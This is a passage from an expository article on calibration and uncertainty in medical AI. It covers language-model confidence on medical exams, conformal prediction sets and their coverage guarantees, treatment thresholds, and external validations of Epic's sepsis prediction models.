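for every group G on the list and every stated risk p, except for combinations too rare to test. It is stricter than moderate calibration, which covers all patients together, and weaker than strong calibration. The age model fails as soon as "normal lactate" is on the list, because older patients in that group have a stated risk of 30% and an observed rate of 10%. An algorithm can repair such a model by finding a group and risk level with too large a gap, moving the predictions there to the observed rate, and searching again. Each repair lowers the Brier score on the data, so the process eventually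 stops.

The main difficulty with multicalibration, which requires stated probabilities to match outcomes within each listed group, is getting enough data on small groups. Estimating a rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 250 patients. If a group makes up 2% of a hospital's patients and a tenth of them receive a particular risk level, only one patient in 500 counts towards that check, so the hospital would need records of about 125,000 patients. Halving the margin of error would quadruple that number. Adding more large groups requires much less extra data, because the same patient can count towards several. But more checks also produce more false alarms. If a hospital ran 200 checks at the 5% level, about ten would fail by chance even if the model were right. Multicalibration also doesn't protect groups that are missing from the list or whose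 membership isn't recorded.

### Confidence from language models

A language model can answer "pneumonia" without giving a probability. Researchers can look up the probability the model assigned to the text of its answer, ask the model to write down its confidence, or ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. These methods can produce very different numbers.

As it writes, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. It measured how well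 each separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and token probability from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 typically stated 100% confidence but answered only about 60% of the questions correctly.

Token probabilities are harder to use outside such tests. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their makers did not provide token probabilities. In free text, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition, but the probability is split between the two wordings. Tang and Chen therefore trained a medical model to give a probability for each option on a list, and compared it with a version of the same model that wrote text. The new model had a lower ECE than the text-writing version for classifying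 images (0.08 vs. 0.26), identifying findings on chest X-rays (0.01 vs. 0.30), counting cells (0.04 vs. 0.42) and estimating measurements (0.09 vs. 0.13). The output format may not explain the whole difference, because the new model also had more detailed training signals. Tang and Chen also had to reconstruct the text-writing version's probabilities, which worked especially badly for counting.

A model's stated confidence is the easiest number to obtain, and recent models' stated confidence is better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060, GPT-5 0.063, GPT-5-mini 0.091, GPT-5-nano 0.092, Gemini 2.5 0.094 and GPT-4o 0.127. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy,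 at 90.4%, but only the fifth-best calibration. Calibration also varied by specialty, from an ECE of 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of that variation is chance, because each specialty had only 100 questions.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) drew 500 questions from the same collection and found an ECE of 0.040 for GPT-5 and 0.119 for GPT-4o. The small open model Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.489, because its average confidence was 99% and its accuracy 50%. Adding a warning that clinical details might be missing hardly changed any model's confidence. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose one of the wrong options 81% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 62% of the time.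 GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and it gave fewer wrong answers with high confidence than GPT-4o, but it was no longer well calibrated. The test is somewhat unfair, since the altered questions contained as much information as before and lacked only the right option.

It did not carry over to images either. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases, 20 times each. The ECE of GPT-5's first stated confidence was 0.176, about three to four times its value on the written questions, and GPT-4o's was 0.468. Han and colleagues compared this with three scores that use agreement between the repeated answers:

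| ECE on 94 ultrasound cases | First stated confidence | Share of most common answer | Entropy score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.266 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.356 |

The entropy score is 1 when all 20 answers agree and 0 when they spread evenly over the five options. The combined score multiplies an answer's share by its average stated confidence, so an answer that appears 12 times in 20 with 80% confidence scores 48%. Because this product can never exceed either of its parts, it would lower the ECE of most overconfident models even if agreement were unrelated to which answers were right. Han and colleagues also designed the combined score after seeing the data, and with 94 cases the margins of error overlap for GPT-5. The AUROC,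 which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, gives better evidence that agreement helps, at least for some models. It rose from 0.53 with the first stated confidence to 0.83 with the combined score for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.68, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Generating 20 answers with GPT-5 took about half an hour per case, compared with just over a minute for one.

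Repeated answers can also agree because the model makes the same mistake every time. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a medical model whose answers rarely changed when the question was reworded, although it barely used the image.

### Correcting language models

Developers can also apply Platt or temperature scaling to stated confidence, or train the model further to state its confidence more accurately. In the table, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

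| Models and task | Correction | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three open models, closed questions about medical images | Platt scaling | 0.243 | 0.038 | Unchanged |
| The same models, open questions | Platt scaling | 0.419 | 0.042 | Unchanged |
| MedGemma-27B, types of bowel tissue | Temperature scaling | 0.553 | 0.106 | Unchanged, about 0.50 |
| MedGemma-4B, average of three image tests | Further training | 0.416 | 0.155 | 0.549 to 0.693 |

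The results for the three open models come from *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, in which Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) used mid-sized versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT. In a wider test of eight models, they found that all were overconfident, larger ones were no better calibrated, and no prompt wording consistently helped. Platt scaling reduced calibration error far more than rewording did. But on closed questions InternVL3's AUROC was 0.52 both before and after scaling, so a doctor could hardly use the corrected probabilities to find its mistakes. To better separate correct answers from wrong ones, Byun and colleagues altered the image, observed how the model's output changed, and used this to measure whether each answer depended on the image. Adding this measure raised the AUROC by about 5 percentage points on average across the eight models.

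MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google, is an extreme case. Sinhal and colleagues asked it to sort 10,004 images into nine tissue types. It was right 41% of the time and gave the same confidence for 96% of the images. On the images they used to fit the correction, its stated confidence never fell below 90%. The best temperature was 200, the highest in their search range, which turns every confidence between 90% and 100% into one between 50% and 52%. The ECE fell by four-fifths only because 50% is closer to 41% than the original confidences were. The prompt contributed to the problem. Adding step-by-step instructions raised the AUROC from about 0.50 to just over 0.60 on a sample of the images, though it lowered accuracy.

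Further training can improve the ranking, because it changes the confidence of individual answers instead of adjusting them all by one rule. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma-4B on each question with and without the image, so that its confidence would fall when it lost evidence it needed. On the easiest of their three tests, a rival method based on varied prompts had the lower ECE, 0.050 against 0.184. But that method had grouped most confidences near the model's average accuracy, and its AUROC was only 0.69. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.93 and a better Brier score. On the hardest test, where the model answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, the training cut the ECE from 0.656 to 0.184, but the AUROC was 0.51, so the model's confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

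## Prediction sets and what their guarantee covers

A system can also express uncertainty by giving a prediction set, a list of possible answers designed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. When the answer is a number, the set is a range. A popular way to build these sets is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one, and mathematically guarantees coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. But the guarantee applies to the average across cases, so coverage can be much lower in a particular hospital or for a particular diagnosis or kind of patient.

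### Building a set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and m labelled cases that the model did not train on, known as the calibration sample. Developers give each of these cases a score for how badly the model fits the true answer. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. They then choose an error rate α, sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as a cut-off, where

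k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new case, the set contains every possible answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a clinic has 19 labelled photographs of skin lesions and wants 90% coverage. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, each set will contain every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

| New patient | Mole | Melanoma | Benign keratosis | Prediction set |
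|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 3% | 2% | Mole |
| B | 82% | 17% | 1% | Mole |
| C | 55% | 35% | 10% | Mole, melanoma |
| D | 25% | 70% | 5% | Mole, melanoma |

When the calibration sample is too small for a strict target, every set has to list every answer. With ten calibration cases and a 95% target, for example, k would be 11, but there are only ten scores.

The simplest score can also produce an empty set, when no answer is probable enough. A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely answer, until it reaches the true one. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for large sets. Both are designed to give larger sets for harder cases.

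Whichever score the developers choose, the guarantee is

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee rests on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 scores. In the example there are 20 scores, so the new patient's score has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. The assumption can fail when a model is used at a new hospital. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found that coverage fell below the target on tissue images from new clinics until they recalibrated on 1,000 of those images.

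This argument holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model has larger sets, but its coverage is still 90%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared several models that screen photographs of the retina for disease. Before the conformal step, their sets contained the right answer in 0% to 37% of cases. Afterwards, coverage was close to the target even for the worst model. The conformal step left the models' probabilities as wrong as before, and *Beyond Accuracy* cautions that good coverage alone does not show that a system is clinically useful.

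### Coverage after a single calibration

The guaranteed 90% is an average over both the clinic's patients and all the calibration samples it might have drawn. But the clinic draws only one sample and may use the resulting cut-off for years. If that sample happens to contain mostly easy cases, the cut-off will be too low, and the sets will omit the true answer too often until the clinic recalibrates.

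In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort images of colon tissue into nine types, calibrated it many times on different small samples, and checked each calibration's coverage on other images. With 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed, but 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%.

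Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figure. With 10 calibration cases, k is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the cut-off is the highest score in the sample. Coverage falls below 85% only if none of the 10 cases came from the 15% of all cases with the highest scores. The chance of this is 0.85^10, or about 0.20.

In larger samples, coverage falls below 85% when no more than m − k of the calibration cases come from the hardest 15%. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this. Kladny and colleagues recommend an equivalent formula as the guarantee that matters to a hospital.

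| Calibration cases (m) | Score used as cut-off (k) | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest | 90.9% | 20% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 11% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 90.0% | 1.5% |

The average hardly changes from row to row, so papers can correctly describe the guarantee as independent of sample size. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a 2026 study of lung cancer, says that it "holds at any sample size". A hospital that calibrated on only a few dozen patients for this reason would run a considerable risk. This risk largely disappears with plenty of data. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a 2025 study of multiple sclerosis, calibrated its model on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients,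 and the observed error rate stayed very close to the chosen one.

Guaranteeing a limit on rare but serious errors takes even more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds prediction sets that aim to limit severe mistakes, such as leaving a dangerous condition untreated, and then tests whether there is enough data to support the claimed limit. The data supported a 5% limit in two of three medical imaging tasks and a 1% limit in none. Even if a system makes no severe errors, it takes about 60 severe cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate on such cases is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. The method needs more cases than this when it tests several claims at once, because it corrects for the multiple tests.

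### Coverage for one diagnosis or one patient

Prediction sets can also reach 90% coverage overall while falling short on the diagnosis that matters most. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to recognise seven skin conditions and calibrated them on 500 images. Coverage met the target overall, but it was above target for ordinary moles, the most common class, and below target for every other condition, including melanoma. All the conditions share one cut-off, so many easy moles can offset missed melanomas in the average.

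Developers can restore the guarantee for each diagnosis by calibrating each one separately. But each diagnosis then needs its own calibration sample, and a clinic with only 10 confirmed melanomas would again have a 20% chance of coverage below 85% for melanoma. Calibrating by sex, age or skin colour as well divides the data further. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with enough labelled cases to do this might do better to use them to improve the model.

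Few studies report enough to judge coverage by patient group. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, built prediction sets with an 80% coverage target for two collections of skin images, one mostly from white patients and one from Asian patients. For each condition, they counted how often the true diagnosis was one of the two most probable answers in the set. The figure was between 80% and 100% for men and women in three age bands in the first collection, and roughly 70% to 90% in the second, which had no data on age or sex. They do not report by group how often the whole set contained the true diagnosis. The two collections also had separate models and different numbers of diagnoses, 8 and 12, so the gap between their results may have little to do with ethnicity.

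*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how good average coverage can hide bad predictions. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for patients with acute kidney failure. They asked it 30 times per patient whether the patient was at risk of dying in hospital, and used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" to build prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. They used half of the 1,354 records for calibration and half for testing, with equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived.

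| | Died | Survived | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.7% | 81.1% | 90.4% |
| Sets with both outcomes | 54.2% | 79.9% | 67.1% |
| Sets with one outcome | 45.8% | 20.1% | 32.9% |

Overall coverage met the target even though the model's own yes-or-no answers were right only 53% of the time, mainly because two-thirds of the sets contained both death and survival. Such a set is always correct but gives a doctor no information. All the errors, 9.6% of cases, were among the 32.9% of sets that named a single outcome, and about 29% of those sets were wrong. Almost all the errors involved patients who survived. Of every 100 survivors, about 20 received a set with a single outcome, and for 19 of them that outcome was death.

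The results would be worse on a real ward. Only 19% of the full group of patients died. If the cut-off and the rates in the table stayed the same, overall coverage would drop to about 85%, and about 63% of the patients whose set contained only "death" would survive. Families and doctors might consider withdrawing treatment because of such a prediction. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and suggest calibrating each outcome separately. But they also present the method as a way to measure uncertainty for individual patients, which these figures do not support.

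A 95% prediction set is often read as having a 95% chance of containing a particular patient's true diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, says that a patient whose set contains diseases B and D has one of the two "with 95% probability". Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn against this interpretation in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* and compare it to a familiar mistake about confidence intervals. The 95% is how often the procedure produces a set containing the true diagnosis, over many patients and calibration samples. The chance for a given patient may be much higher or lower, and mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual without further assumptions about the data.

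### What else is in the set

Coverage measures only whether a set contains the true answer, so sets can score well even if they include answers that no doctor would consider. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using cell images from cervical smears taken at a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts each sorted 438 images into four classes: normal, mildly abnormal, severely abnormal, or an artefact of the slide. The researchers compared these labels with the sets from three networks. The table gives the range across the networks for a 95% coverage target, and "simple score" means 1 minus the model's probability.

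| Method | Coverage of the experts' majority label | Average answers per set | Average share of listed answers that at least one expert chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 89–93% | 1.6–1.9 | 77–82% |
| APS | 94–96% | 2.1–2.3 | 68–73% |
| RAPS | 97–98% | 2.2–2.5 | 63–69% |

The methods with better coverage achieved it with longer sets, and none of the four experts had chosen up to 37% of the answers in an average set. Only about a third of the sets matched the experts' labels exactly. Exact matching is a severe test, because conformal prediction does not aim to reproduce disagreement between experts, and these experts agreed only moderately. But a clinician who sees a needless "severely abnormal" in a set may order an unnecessary biopsy. The simple score also missed its 95% target with all three networks. The test images came from different slides than the calibration images, and a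 different mix of experts had labelled them, so the two groups may not have been exchangeable.

Hagos and colleagues also tested whether the sets would grow when the networks were given unfamiliar images. When they added noise to the images, the sets grew for only one network. When they replaced the cervical cells with bone marrow cells, which belong to none of the four classes, the sets grew for only one network, a different one. A small set is therefore weak evidence that an image is of a kind the model was trained to classify.

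### Whether people decide better with sets

A person still has to turn a prediction set into a decision. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised experiment with 450 members of the public, who either named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, judged the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three likeliest answers, and some saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as the list of three. Participants given conformal sets were more accurate than those given fixed lists on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists.

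The advantage came mostly from easy cases, where the set held a single answer. When a less efficient method raised the average length of the emotion sets from 2.49 answers to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The experiment supports sets over fixed lists, but it did not compare sets with probabilities, because both groups saw their answers without rankings or numbers. On two of the three tasks, participants would have done better by copying the model's first choice, which was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task, but they could not tell which answer that was when a set listed several.

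In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 participants each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They had either no help, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set sorted from most to least likely. On ordinary images, sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. On images the researchers had corrupted with blur, snow or frost, participants were more accurate with sets.

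The result for corrupted images may depend on how the researchers chose them. On the harder corrupted images, the sets contained the right label 90% of the time, while the top-ten list contained it 60% of the time in one group of images and 20% in the other. The sets reached 90% because they were longer, with an average of 30 labels in the first group and 91 in the second. A participant who could not make out a blurred picture was therefore much more likely to find the right label in the set than in the top-ten list. The guarantee does not cover corrupted images, since they differ from the calibration images, so the sets might not keep this advantage with another model or another kind of damage. A longer list also would not help doctors who are choosing only between benign and malignant.

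Prediction sets can also help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 600 people on three tasks: guessing occupations from photographs, guessing occupations from short biographies, and recognising emotions in recorded speech. They measured how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer about each group, such as older people or women, and divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means every group benefited equally.

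| Task | Groups | One cut-off for everyone | Separate cut-offs to equalise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | Sex | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion in speech | Sex | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage, the usual remedy when a model performs badly for some groups, made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. To raise coverage for a group that is hard to predict, developers have to lengthen its sets, and people decide less accurately with longer sets. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were slightly lower with equal-coverage sets than with no help, although the difference could be due to chance. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set length instead.

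That advice may not suit medicine, because following it can make the difficult group's sets omit the true answer more often. These experiments counted every wrong answer equally, whereas a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital might reasonably accept less accurate guesses about older patients in return for fewer missed cancers. The participants were also members of the public, not clinicians, and they learned the correct answer after every trial, which doctors seldom do.

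Hullman and colleagues argue that a set is harder to act on than a probability, whatever its coverage. A doctor can compare a calibrated probability with a threshold, but a set doesn't show which of its answers is more likely. In the skin clinic, patients C and D have the same set, though the model gives melanoma a probability of 35% for one and 70% for the other. Only someone who wants to guard against the worst case has a clear best rule, which is to choose the action whose worst result, among the answers in the set, is least bad. For both C and D, that action is a biopsy.

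Even a cautious doctor following this rule would not order a biopsy for patient B, whose set contains only "mole" although the model gives melanoma a probability of 17%. Clinicians have told researchers that they would use sets to rule out dangerous conditions, and an omission like this one could then do great harm. A lower α would add melanoma to B's set, but it would also lengthen other patients' sets. The clinic could instead print the model's probabilities beside the answers. If well calibrated, they would distinguish A from B and C from D. None of the three experiments tested that combination.

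## From a probability to an action in hospitals

The right threshold for treating a patient depends on how much good and how much harm the treatment can do. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it and H the harm of treating someone who does not, each compared with leaving that person untreated. Treatment brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H, so it is worthwhile when

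pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treating a patient with sepsis is nine times the harm of treating a patient without it, the threshold for treatment is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. By the same formula, a clinic that prescribes heart drugs at a risk of 20% or more accepts up to four unnecessary prescriptions for each necessary one.

The same probability can call for different actions in different patients. In *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, Bench (2026) calculated follow-up thresholds for wearable devices that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. If a patient with a missed diagnosis had a 2.5% chance of a stroke within a year, follow-up was worth its cost when the probability of atrial fibrillation was above 38.1%. The threshold fell to 29.3% when the chance of a stroke was 3.7%, and to 21.8% when it was 5.5%.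 A probability of 25% would justify follow-up only at the highest of these stroke risks. Bench calls this a toy model, and it counts only money.

B should include only the benefit that acting on the prediction adds. If doctors have already ordered antibiotics, a sepsis alert adds nothing, however accurate it is. H also depends on the action. A nurse's second look at a patient takes a few minutes, so the threshold for it should be much lower than for a course of antibiotics.

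The rule works only if p is right. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a 20% risk of sepsis and the other 800 have a 2% risk. The threshold is still 10%, so each needed treatment counts as +9 and each unnecessary one as −1.

| Model | Stated risk for the 200 | Stated risk for the 800 | Patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% | 2% | 200 | +200 |
| Too low | 8% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
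| Too high | 40% | 15% | 1,000 | −440 |

All three models rank the patients correctly by risk, with an AUROC of 0.77. Doctors using the calibrated model treat the 200 high-risk patients, of whom 40 need treatment and 160 do not, for a net benefit of 360 − 160 = 200. Doctors using the second model treat nobody and lose that benefit. Doctors using the third also treat the 800 low-risk patients, and the harm to the 784 of them who did not need treatment outweighs all the benefits, so the hospital would do better with no model.

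### When conditions change

A model can be calibrated when a hospital installs it and wrong a year later, or wrong from the start in the hospital next door. The simplest cause is a change in how common the disease is. If sepsis patients look the same in two hospitals but the disease is more common in one, the odds for a given patient change in proportion:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

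Among the four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model, the sepsis rate was 2.2% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU). By this formula, a patient with a 20% risk at MetroHealth would have a 46% risk at OHSU. Using MetroHealth's probabilities unchanged at OHSU would understate that patient's risk by more than half.

Hospitals also differ in their records and equipment. They do not all use the same billing codes for sepsis, so a model that learned from the codes in one place may have learned local coding habits. Epic's second model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a blood count. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that gap, which removed 9.8% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Treatment can also change. If doctors start giving antibiotics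 earlier, as the model's own alerts can lead them to do, fewer patients with the same early signs will go on to organ failure, and the old probabilities will be too high.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought several of these changes at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts from the first Epic model rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not check how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the increase may have been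 justified.

A model's own uncertainty often does not rise in such conditions, so it does not warn the staff. The model computes its confidence from patterns in its training data, and an unfamiliar case can resemble a familiar one closely enough to get a confident answer. If only the link between the measurements and the disease has changed, for example because of a new treatment, each patient's measurements contain no sign of the change.

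Bench recalibrated a heart-rhythm classifier's confidence on separate data, then tested it on 15,377 recordings from wearable sensors, with and without added noise. On the original recordings, discarding the least confident half of the predictions removed 82% of the errors. On the noisy ones, it removed 50%, no better than discarding half at random. The noise also raised the classifier's error rate from 25% to 43%. The noise was artificial and fairly heavy, so ordinary wear on a sensor might do less damage.

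Hospitals therefore have to watch for shift from outside the model. They can track the alert rate daily, because counting alerts does not require knowing who fell ill. A jump in the rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the alerts are wrong. Hospitals need outcomes to determine that, and outcomes accumulate slowly. If a model predicts 50 cases of sepsis a month, the actual count will usually fall between about 36 and 64 even if the model is accurate, so a month with 60 cases is weak evidence of a problem. A year with 720 cases instead of 600 would be strong evidence that the stated risks are too low, but by then the hospital will have relied on them for a year.

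Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tracked the second Epic model weekly for nearly six months at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and detected no decline. But they tracked only the AUROC and a related measure of ranking, which can stay steady while the stated risks become inaccurate.

If a hospital finds that its probabilities have drifted, the smallest repair is to shift them all by the same amount on the log-odds scale. If there are 20% more cases than predicted, for example, adding about 0.18 would raise a 5% risk to 5.9%. If the risks are also too extreme, the hospital can use Platt scaling. If the model has become worse at ranking patients by risk, the hospital has to retrain it. Each step needs a larger number of recent cases than the one before. A hospital that uses raw scores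 also has to choose its alert cut-off again.

### The Epic sepsis model from 2018 to 2026

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, reported a much worse result. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and its calibration was poor. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), missing 1,709.

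Of the patients the model flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. By the threshold formula, evaluating someone with a 12% risk is worthwhile if finding a case is worth more than about seven unnecessary evaluations. The bigger problem was that the alerts added little. Only 183 flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

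The two sets of figures differ mostly because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Michigan used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

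Later studies supported this explanation. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on progressively earlier predictions. According to *Becker's Hospital Review*, accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An earlier test of the same model without those limits had given 87%. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the patient data partly reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Epic replied that hospitals with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

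Results also varied widely between hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues cite AUROCs for the first model from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study of more than 800,000 patient encounters. It found that the model did worse in the hospitals where a good warning would be most useful, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

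Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own past patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. In the 2026 test, Wong and colleagues found that it beat the first version at all four health systems. The first version's AUROCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The table gives the second version's results, with each system's alert cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

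| Health system | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| OHSU | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

The lead time applies to the cases the model caught, and it ends at a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours to reduce the total number of alerts, though that would not make any single alert more likely to be right.

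An AUROC of 0.9 can also overstate how well a model performs on the wards. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, but about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The result also varied from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions of sepsis.

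The second version's scores are still not probabilities, so a hospital cannot put them straight into the threshold formula. When Dutta and colleagues treated them as probabilities, the expected calibration error was at least 0.05. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis by that definition, so the average error was larger than the average risk. At a cut-off of 9 points, the model caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

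The definition of sepsis may also place its onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition used to train the second version. At Emory, the model's median warning came 1.9 hours before patients met that definition.

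Neither 2026 study tested whether patients did better, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Hospitals could install it without a regulator's approval because US rules exempt it from review before sale, according to Hekler and Buettner. Review would not necessarily have led to a randomised trial. Of the 521 AI devices authorised by the US regulator in a count they cite, 22 had gone through one.

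### TREWS and the limits of an unrandomised comparison

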